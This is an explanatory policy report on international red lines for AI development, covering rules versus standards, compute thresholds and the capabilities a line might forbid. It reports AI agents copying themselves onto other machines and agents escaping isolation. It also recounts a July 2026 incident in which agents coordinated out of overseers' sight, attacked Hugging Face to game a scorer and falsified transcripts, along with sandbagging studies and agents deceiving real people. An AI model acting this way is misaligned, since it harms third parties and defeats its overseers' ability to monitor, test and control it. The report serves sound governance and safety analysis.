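# Red Lines for AI Development and the Problem of Rogue Actors

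## What a red line for AI development is

A red line for AI development is a limit that researchers, companies and governments agree in advance not to cross, whatever they might gain by crossing it. Some proposals would forbid superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Others would forbid AI that copies itself without permission, or would cap the computing used for a single model. In each case, the parties do not reconsider the limit when a laboratory comes close to it.

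In September 2025 two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition to governments. They define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The words "under any circumstances" distinguish a red line from an ordinary safety decision, in which a large enough benefit can justify a risk. People who agree on a red line weigh the risks and benefits once, beforehand, and don't weigh them again in each case.

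### Rules and standards

A red line for AI development is what lawyers call a rule, as distinct from a standard. Drink-driving law can take either form. A legislature sets a standard if it forbids people to drive when they are unfit to and leaves a court to decide in each case whether the driver was unfit. It sets a rule if it forbids anyone to drive with more than 0.5 grams of alcohol per litre of blood, as many European countries do, and a police officer with a meter can then usually check whether a driver has broken it.

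In the same example, blood alcohol is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the actual danger, bad driving. The figure of 0.5 grams is a threshold, the measurable value at which the law treats the line as reached. AI developers cannot measure danger directly either, so they also look for proxies. The best known is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's memo *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes perplexity, alongside other tests, as the basis for thresholds that all laboratories would share.

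Much of what governments and companies have signed so far consists of standards. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published in November. The developers among them promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The developer will initially decide what is appropriate, so if it declined an evaluation, critics would find it hard to show that it had broken its promise.

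A rule is easier to police than a standard. Rival states and rival laboratories often have no judge whom they all accept, so an agreement between them needs a kind of breach that everybody can recognise without one. A rule is also harder to argue away. A laboratory nearing a limit is badly placed to judge whether to stop, because it has already spent the money, a competitor may be weeks behind, and the next model is only a little more capable than the last one, which did no harm. Every such step can look reasonable under a standard, whereas a rule only requires the staff to check whether a number is above the threshold. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends that developers prove in advance that their systems will stay within the line, because fines and criminal penalties would come only after the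 gravest harms, such as an irreversible loss of human control, had already happened.

A rule will forbid some harmless conduct and allow some dangerous conduct. Some drivers who would be safe at 0.6 grams lose their licences, while exhausted ones who have drunk nothing drive on. A cap on training compute would likewise stop a very large model for forecasting the weather and let through a small one trained to design viruses. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that both complaints already come up in the American debate. When Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits in November 2026, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objected that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs and that the scheme would not work for the many small custom models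 in business use. Safety advocates have long pointed to the dangers of small models, especially those that people can download and alter. Wherever the threshold is set, lowering it to catch more of the dangerous small models also catches more of the harmless ones.

How sharp a rule remains depends on its wording. The essay on the OECD's site recommends marking one boundary where a behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable, then working through cases until the grey area between them is negligible. This suits self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act, but it suits "power-seeking" much less well. One tentative definition in the essay covers any action that leaves an AI system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That might already include an agent renting a few extra servers for its user, and someone would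 still have to judge what counts as "substantially" greater.

### Bans on use, bans on building, and tripwires

People use the phrase "red line" for three different things. The first is a ban on certain uses of a system that is itself legal. For example, the European Union's AI Act forbids public social scoring, and the United States and China have agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

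Some red lines forbid developers from building certain systems at all. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists, among its examples, a ban on developing any system that its operators could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

A tripwire is a threshold that triggers a response the parties agreed on in advance. In September 2026, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could, among other things, convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The response could also be an inspection, or a halt until the developer has better safeguards. A tripwire allows developers to reach the threshold but forbids them to continue without the response, and to that extent it contains a red line.

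Many tripwires combine a rule with a standard. Under OpenAI's November memo, a laboratory could go beyond each threshold only after demonstrating "sufficient safeguards", and the company concedes that interpreting such requirements will take some judgement. Two laboratories could therefore reach the same threshold and respond very differently.

Red lines on using AI and red lines on building it can overlap. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* includes impersonation under both. As a ban on use, the red line forbids people from directing a model to pose as somebody. As a limit on behaviour, it requires developers to build a model that never claims to be human, even when instructed to, and that resists users who try to trick it. The limit on behaviour moves the burden from millions of users to a handful of companies, but those companies must then prove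 that their models comply, which the essay says they probably cannot do with present methods.

This report focuses on tripwires and bans on building AI systems, because a ban on use takes effect only once a system exists, and it is hard to stop a trained model from spreading.

### How developers train a model, and why others can copy it

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers begin with a neural network, in effect a very long formula whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, are random at first. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network computes a probability for every word that might come next. The program then checks which word actually follows and adjusts each weight very slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this across trillions of words.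 Developers then train the model further on tasks that can be scored, such as mathematics problems with known answers or computer code that either runs or fails, and reinforce whatever scores well. Because developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, they find out what a new model can do largely by testing it, which makes it hard to forbid an ability before it appears.

Training compute, by contrast, is a quantity that developers can estimate before they start. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation is

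C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of weights and D the number of words or word fragments in the training text. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the network makes a forecast and in about four more when the program works out how to correct it, hence the six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take some 475 years over this. Ten thousand such chips would take about 17 days, if they all ran without interruption.

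All that work produces a file. At two bytes per weight, the model in the example fills 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes four or five hours to download over a 100-megabit connection. Whoever holds the file has the model, with every ability that training gave it, and can run it on a tiny fraction of the hardware used to train it. Some developers deliberately publish the file. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an "open-weight" model, study it, train it further or strip out its safeguards. The Paris Declaration acknowledges that risk and mentions "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, but it also seeks to preserve the benefits of open weights for research and innovation. A developer cannot recall the copies once the file has been published or stolen, so a ban on building a model has to work before or during training.

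### From the pause letter to the calls of 2026

The first widely known attempt at such a line was an open letter of 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It was issued by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* that the pause would affect only the very small group of developers able to train such models, and would leave other research and existing products alone.

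The line worked poorly as a rule because the letter did not define "powerful". The institute's own explanation used "larger" instead, but a larger model can be weaker than a smaller one with better training. It also suggested using training computation as a proxy, but OpenAI had not disclosed the figure for GPT-4, so other laboratories could not compare their own training runs with it. The signatories wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, they did not explain how anyone would verify it. Outsiders could not have distinguished a laboratory that was observing the pause from one that was merely between training runs. In April 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

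No general pause followed, and governments did not impose one, although the signatories had asked them to if the companies refused. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, and today's frontier models are far beyond the line, as are many open-weight models.

Another idea from the same spring has lasted better. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The threshold was a tripwire, and OpenAI had at least considered how to detect a breach, since it suggested tracking computing and energy use.

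Later appeals named dangers instead of a product. Scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 asked for red lines against catastrophic risks, as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), and the Global Call of 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued a new statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, which had a minimum term, the ban would have no set length, and those who want to build superintelligence would bear the burden of proof.

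By the autumn of 2026, heads of AI laboratories were themselves asking for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now favors slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents in an incident at OpenAI carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks that even an extra year or two, well spent on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. He still opposes a complete halt, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls it infeasible and undesirable.

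Governments have moved towards red lines without setting a numerical threshold. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the leaders' call of September 2026 is not binding and specifies no thresholds, and that neither the United States nor China appeared among its signatories at the launch. The Paris Declaration commits developers to mechanisms for shutting their models down but contains no red line. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to work out a global framework for AI risks within a year. British and American legislators have also introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

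### Parties, outsiders and rogue actors

Any such agreement binds only its parties, the laboratories or states that have accepted the red line. Most outsiders could not build a frontier model, so they do the agreement no harm. A rogue actor is a person, group, company or state that crosses the line or intends to, whether it is an outsider or a party that cheats. Suppose the fishermen around a lake agree to limit their catch so that the stock can recover, but a newcomer who never signed takes as much as he likes and one of the signatories secretly exceeds his limit. The stock shrinks despite the others' restraint, and they soon ask why they should hold back. Laboratories already raise similar concerns. OpenAI reports that in September 2026 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety work, which weakened its competitive position, and complains that it makes such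 decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Amodei gives the prospect of authoritarian states building AI first as one reason against stopping altogether. A single rogue laboratory can also do more damage than a single greedy fisherman, because publishing the weights of a forbidden model lets anyone with the necessary hardware run it.

As of December 2026, no binding international red line for AI development exists, only voluntary pledges, draft treaties and bills. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement, while the models kept growing more powerful.

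## The capabilities a line would forbid and the tests for them

Three texts set out capabilities that a red line might forbid. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the scientists who met in Beijing that March as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), contains five lines, and its signatories meant to add more. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* endorses no specific line, but its organisers publish examples and report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held after the launch. Because the organisers convened the workshops themselves, this agreement is weak evidence of what the United States or China would accept. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, names only superintelligence.

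| Danger | IDAIS (March 2024) | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025–26) | *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or improving itself | Ability to do so without human approval and assistance | Systems capable of it without human authorisation | – |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantial help with designing them | Deployment of systems that facilitate their development | – |
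| Cyberattacks | Ability to carry out seriously harmful attacks autonomously | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | – |
| Deceiving or escaping overseers | Ability to mislead designers or regulators consistently | Systems that nobody can shut down at once | – |
| Power-seeking | Actions that unduly increase a system's power | – | – |
| Autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, harm to children | – | All three | – |
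| Superintelligence | – | – | Its development, until scientists and the public agree |

Four of the five Beijing lines concern what a system can do or help people to do, and three of those use the words "able to". A model crosses one of those three lines as soon as it has the ability, even if it never uses it and its developer never releases the model. The line on power-seeking forbids conduct instead. Several of the Global Call's examples forbid only release or deployment, so a laboratory could build the system as long as it didn't release or deploy it. The same model can therefore violate one list but not the other.

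### Copying itself without approval

Under the Beijing statement, no system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Safety researchers worry about copying because containing an agent that has spread requires finding and disabling every copy.

Researchers first tested the component skills. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers acquiring money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on another machine and keeping them running. The five frontier models tested could rent cloud servers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled with the identity checks that financial services require, and the researchers saw no credible threat yet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracked 11 of the 20 groups of tasks over time. The best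 model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. A model that fails such tasks probably cannot copy itself across the internet, but AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all could carry out the whole sequence.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They gave an agent a single prompt to break into a second computer and install a working copy of a language model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, succeeded in 6 of 37, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 succeeded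 in 12 of 36 runs. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded at the same rate, in 16 of 48 runs.

In another demonstration, the researchers started the same Qwen model on a machine in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to the United States, the copy there attacked a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy attacked one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

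The targets were easy, with one simple flaw each and no further defences, and the researchers had ordered the agents to attack. The Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. Even a low success rate could let the copies multiply. If each copy attacks n machines and takes over a share p of them, it creates n × p further copies, and the number of copies grows whenever n × p is greater than 1. At 6%, the rate that a larger Qwen model achieved at the third step of a similar chain, 17 attempts per copy would be enough. However, each copy would have to find 17 badly protected machines with expensive AI chips.

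These experiments measure ability, not inclination. By the end of 2025, AISI had found no evidence that models copy themselves spontaneously. But Air and colleagues cite work from the same year in which more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. The two findings are compatible if the models copied themselves to finish a job, as an engineer starts more servers when traffic rises. A red line against copying without approval would still cover these cases.

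If the Beijing line is read literally, AI systems crossed it by early 2026. Several models can copy a complete AI system without human assistance, and anyone can download some of them. The line as written concerns what a system is able to do, and an agent that needs no help after the first prompt has that ability whether or not somebody approves. A defender of the current situation could object that a human approved the copying by writing the prompt, and that no experiment has involved a well-defended target, but the agent would still have the ability.

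### Help with biological and chemical weapons

The Beijing statement would forbid AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Evaluators measure steps that legitimate research shares with weapons work, because they cannot have volunteers build a weapon.

The simplest test is an examination. AISI wrote more than 280 open questions in each of biology and chemistry, and specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience answered 38% of the biology questions correctly. Models first beat them in 2024, and the best later scored about 60% higher, or roughly 61% correct. This knowledge does not make anyone competent in a laboratory, so AISI also tests whether models can write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Graders mark each protocol out of ten, and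 a score below five means that an essential component is missing. Models began to pass in late 2024, and laboratory staff confirmed that a selection of the protocols could be carried out.

The most telling result comes from a study in which AISI asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for viral recovery, the re-creation of a virus from scratch. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this as almost five times more likely, which confuses odds with probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, their odds would have been 1 to 4. Odds 4.7 times as high correspond to a success rate of 54%, which is 2.7 times the internet group's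 rate and still a large effect. Transformer also reports that, in AISI's internal studies, novices with AI help succeeded at hard tasks in a real laboratory.

Whether a model has reached the line depends on what counts as "substantially". Nearly quintupling the odds is substantial by most standards, so the models of 2025 had crossed the line for that one step. AISI's results do not cover making a finished weapon, which would also require materials, practical skill and a way to spread the agent. In the same period, models still failed to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Developers' own ratings also differed. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic rated the biological misuse risk of its newest model as medium in 2025, and OpenAI rated its own as high.

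Safeguards further complicate the verdict, because a model that knows how to help may refuse to. AISI compared two systems released six months apart. Its experts took ten minutes to get the earlier one to answer forbidden biological questions and more than seven hours to get the later one to do so. They eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Users can cheaply train the refusals out of open-weight models, which AISI put only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the line permits a dangerous model as long as its safeguards hold, a developer could comply with the line and an equally capable model without safeguards could still be online within months.

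### Offensive cyber operations

The Beijing line on cyberattacks covers the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The Global Call's example is narrower because it forbids only the uncontrolled release of agents with such abilities. It is also more specific. At a minimum, it would cover mass deception schemes that a novice could run to steal passwords, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure, and the discovery of new software flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

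Testers give models the kind of exercises that human cybersecurity specialists train on. AISI found that in early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. By late 2025 they completed half of them, and one model had finished a task that normally requires a specialist with ten years' experience. The length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. In 2026 AISI reported that it was doubling every few months. That year, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

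ExploitGym, published in May 2026 by researchers at several American universities and the Max Planck Institute, is closer to real attacks. Each of its 898 tasks gives the agent a flaw that once affected popular software, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other combination of model and software reached 15. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them on the same test.

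### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The fullest outside account of the attack comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August.

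In July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Most of those later involved were copies of an internal research model that the company did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant the agents to work in isolation. But they found a way to leave each other messages in a software store they could all reach, and a way onto the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few declined, including one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was clearly unethical and that it would not take part.

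The agents were trying to cheat. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 account for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the answers illegitimately, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as the first reports said. OpenAI's scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

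By 12 July the agents had administrator-level control of several of Hugging Face's computing clusters and had taken a limited amount of private data. They then returned to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company identified its own models as the source the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack* relays OpenAI's initial account, in which both companies caught the attack at the same time. The August account also concedes that an OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board in late May, and that monitoring the company already ran elsewhere would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

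The figures are better supported than the account of motives. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, accepted no payment and read unredacted messages and transcripts. However, OpenAI set the period they could examine, and they could not run the main model themselves. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

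Among the Beijing lines, the one on power-seeking fits the incident best. It forbids a system to "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence", whether or not any damage follows. The agents collected passwords and administrator rights at two companies, and OpenAI reports that some abandoned their own tasks to gather access for the group. Applying the word "unduly" requires judgement, but it is hard to see how an agent could be entitled to control another company's servers.

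The clause on cyberattacks is harder to apply. The attack was autonomous, since no human directed it, but Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. On the more natural reading, the clause forbids the ability to carry out harmful attacks. OpenAI's research model then crossed the line, because agents with administrator-level control of a company's production systems could almost certainly have done serious damage had they been trying to. If the clause forbids only the harmful attacks themselves, the agents did not breach it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar failings could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

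The agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The Beijing clause on deception probably does not cover this, because it concerns systems that consistently mislead their designers or regulators. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scorer, not people.

Nobody appears to have invoked the Beijing statement, and nobody treated the incident as a breach of an agreed limit. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The company then voluntarily isolated the research model's weights, paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold. In the week after the disclosure, its chief executive was in Washington pressing for the quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Two members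 of Congress cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their models on government orders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill's duty to report incidents applies only outside structured testing. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test, so the company might not have had to report the attack.

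### Deceiving or escaping overseers

A system crosses the Beijing line on deception if it can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines. The Global Call covers the related danger of escape in its example on shutdown.

Evaluators look above all for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous ability. Models can do this when researchers tell them to, and AISI found that even open-weight models several generations old can do it subtly. AISI tried one type of detector that reads the model's answers and written reasoning, and another that looks for signs of deception in the network's internal activity. The second worked well on small models however hard the task was, but the first became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complex task,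 possibly because honest mistakes are more common on hard tasks and look much like deliberate ones.

AISI ran an automated reader over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests to find out whether models sandbag unprompted. It found no model that reasoned about underperforming on purpose, although a few noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently. The result is encouraging for 2025, but this method would miss a model that held back without writing about it.

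Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents targeted real people and organisations during an AISI cyber test that had open internet access and some safeguards turned off. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. AISI nevertheless said it had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity aimed at a real person, according to a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that by late summer METR had collected 44 cases in which a leading company's agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test environment or made up results.

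AISI questioned models that had cheated in its tests and concluded that their answers were not a reliable way to detect prohibited actions.

Escape is easier to stage in a test. The technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent looks after a service while an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of it to free resources. The testers watch whether the agent copies itself onto other machines to stay available, even where its instructions forbid it to spread. The agents in the July attack went further in one respect, since they kept finding new routes to the internet after OpenAI closed the old ones. But they were trying to complete a test, not to avoid being switched off.

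Models have deceived people and broken out of confinement, but nobody has shown a model doing so consistently, as the Beijing clause requires. This requirement makes the line hard to enforce. A model that could consistently mislead its designers would pass every test, including the one for deception, so developers can only catch models that deceive less consistently.

### How tests go wrong

To show that a model lacks an ability, a developer has to try hard to bring that ability out, a process evaluators call elicitation. The results depend heavily on the software surrounding the model. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software raised the leading models' average success rate on a common programming test by almost 40%. A laboratory that tests only the bare model will underestimate what customers or thieves can get it to do a few months later.

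Refusals cause a similar error. In the copying experiment, GPT-5.4 refused to take part in 46 of 82 runs. Air and colleagues excluded those runs and reported a success rate of 33%. Counting them as failures would have lowered the rate to 15%, which describes the model as sold. The 33% figure is the relevant one for a line on ability because it describes what the model can do if somebody removes the refusals.

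Small samples can also miss an ability. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs, but a model with a true success rate of 6% would do that about one time in twenty. An attacker needs only one success and can make 40 attempts in an afternoon. If those attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds at a 6% rate is 1 − 0.94⁴⁰, or about 92%.

The July attack exposed a gap that testers had hardly considered. ExploitGym measures what one agent can do on one task, but in the attack hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. Wijk and colleagues judge that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached the same results alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Individual scores did not indicate that this would happen, and most of the agents were stuck on tasks that no model had solved.

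Models can also recognise a test and adjust to it. The agents in July found the research paper on ExploitGym, read it and planned around the scoring they expected. Such cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, since OpenAI's scorer would have accepted an improperly obtained answer. Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is. A developer who sees only the score cannot tell whether the model cheated, sandbagged or did neither.

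The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate "convincingly" that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. With present methods, most of the likely errors favour the developer, because weak elicitation, refusals, small samples and sandbagging all make a model look safer. IDAIS also wanted the tests ready before any meaningful risk of a breach arose. Air and colleagues published the first test of the full copying sequence in May 2026, three months after the release of a model that completed it four times out of five.

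### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Even a perfect test needs a threshold, and most published thresholds rely on words such as "substantially", "serious" and "unduly". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no agreed method for quantifying catastrophic risks from AI. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways pumps and valves fail and multiplying the probabilities along each path. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model that works in open-ended settings, and experts often disagree about the basic scenarios as well as the probabilities.

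*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), an earlier edition of the technical report with the shutdown test, proposes a rule for its early warning. At a score of 0.4 on its copying test, developers should add safeguards and monitoring. Its red line is a standard, with no number attached. A model reaches it by copying itself without permission in a way that causes "widespread and critical disruption to digital infrastructure". The report recommends that infrastructure engineers and security specialists help decide whether that could happen.

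Legislators find it easier to put numbers on harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require developers to report incidents that cause ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. Anyone can check such figures, but only after the harm has occurred. Governments elsewhere also tend to wait for something to happen. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. These jurisdictions' prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

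### Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute reported in an early newsletter that almost 65,000 people had signed the October 2025 call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Not all the signatories saw it as a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause human extinction.

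The institute defines superintelligence in two ways. The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most cognitive tasks". AI could meet the looser definition years before the stricter one. A system that beat every human at programming, mathematics and biology but could not run a company or judge a research proposal might meet the looser definition, depending on how one counts tasks, but would fall well short of the stricter one. As of December 2026, no system meets the stricter definition.

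The conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus and strong public support, are no more exact. The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or what percentage of the public would count as strong support. Opinion polls could measure public support, and in the institute's own American poll, 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

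Suppose a laboratory wanted to find out whether its newest model was superintelligent. Human examiners could mark its work where answers are easy to check, even if no human could have found them, as with a mathematical proof or a program that can be tested by running it. They could not do the same for a plan to reorganise an economy or win a war, because the only real test is to carry the plan out. The results would also depend on the model doing its best. A model that outperformed all humans and had a reason to appear weaker would presumably be better at sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, than its examiners were at spotting it.

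Testing would not be safe either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and AISI's attacked strangers, during tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were. Those models were well below superintelligence, and people still took days to notice. To test a superintelligence, a laboratory would have to build it, run it and give it enough freedom to show what it could do, which is what the prohibition is supposed to prevent. A positive result would also come too late, because the weights would already exist and somebody could steal them. Supporters of a ban therefore need a proxy, such as training compute.

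## Drawing the line by training compute

Most proposals for a binding line use training compute as their proxy, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), which reviewed the proposals published since 2023. Compute is attractive mainly because developers can calculate it in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with all the numbers filled in. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would have preferred to limit what models can do, but settled for compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

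Compute is also hard to hide, whereas a better algorithm can be sent by email. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats the usual argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, because a large training run draws a lot of power, states can refuse to sell the chips, and the operations can be added up into a single number. The chips also depend on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest patterns.

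### Two models under the draft agreement

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D needs only the number of weights (N) and of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text (D). Take one model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B of 2024, and another with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, like the smallest Llama 2 of 2023:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

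6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

Under the draft, states would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, including the larger model's, which would use more than six times that much compute. The smaller model falls between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where a developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, wait for inspectors to approve the run in writing, and use only techniques from an approved list. Developers could do training runs below 10²² FLOP without telling anyone, such as training a model with 1 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

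The limit applies to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer could keep the 70 billion weights and cut the text to 2.3 trillion tokens. That run would be legal with approval, but the model would be considerably weaker.

A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

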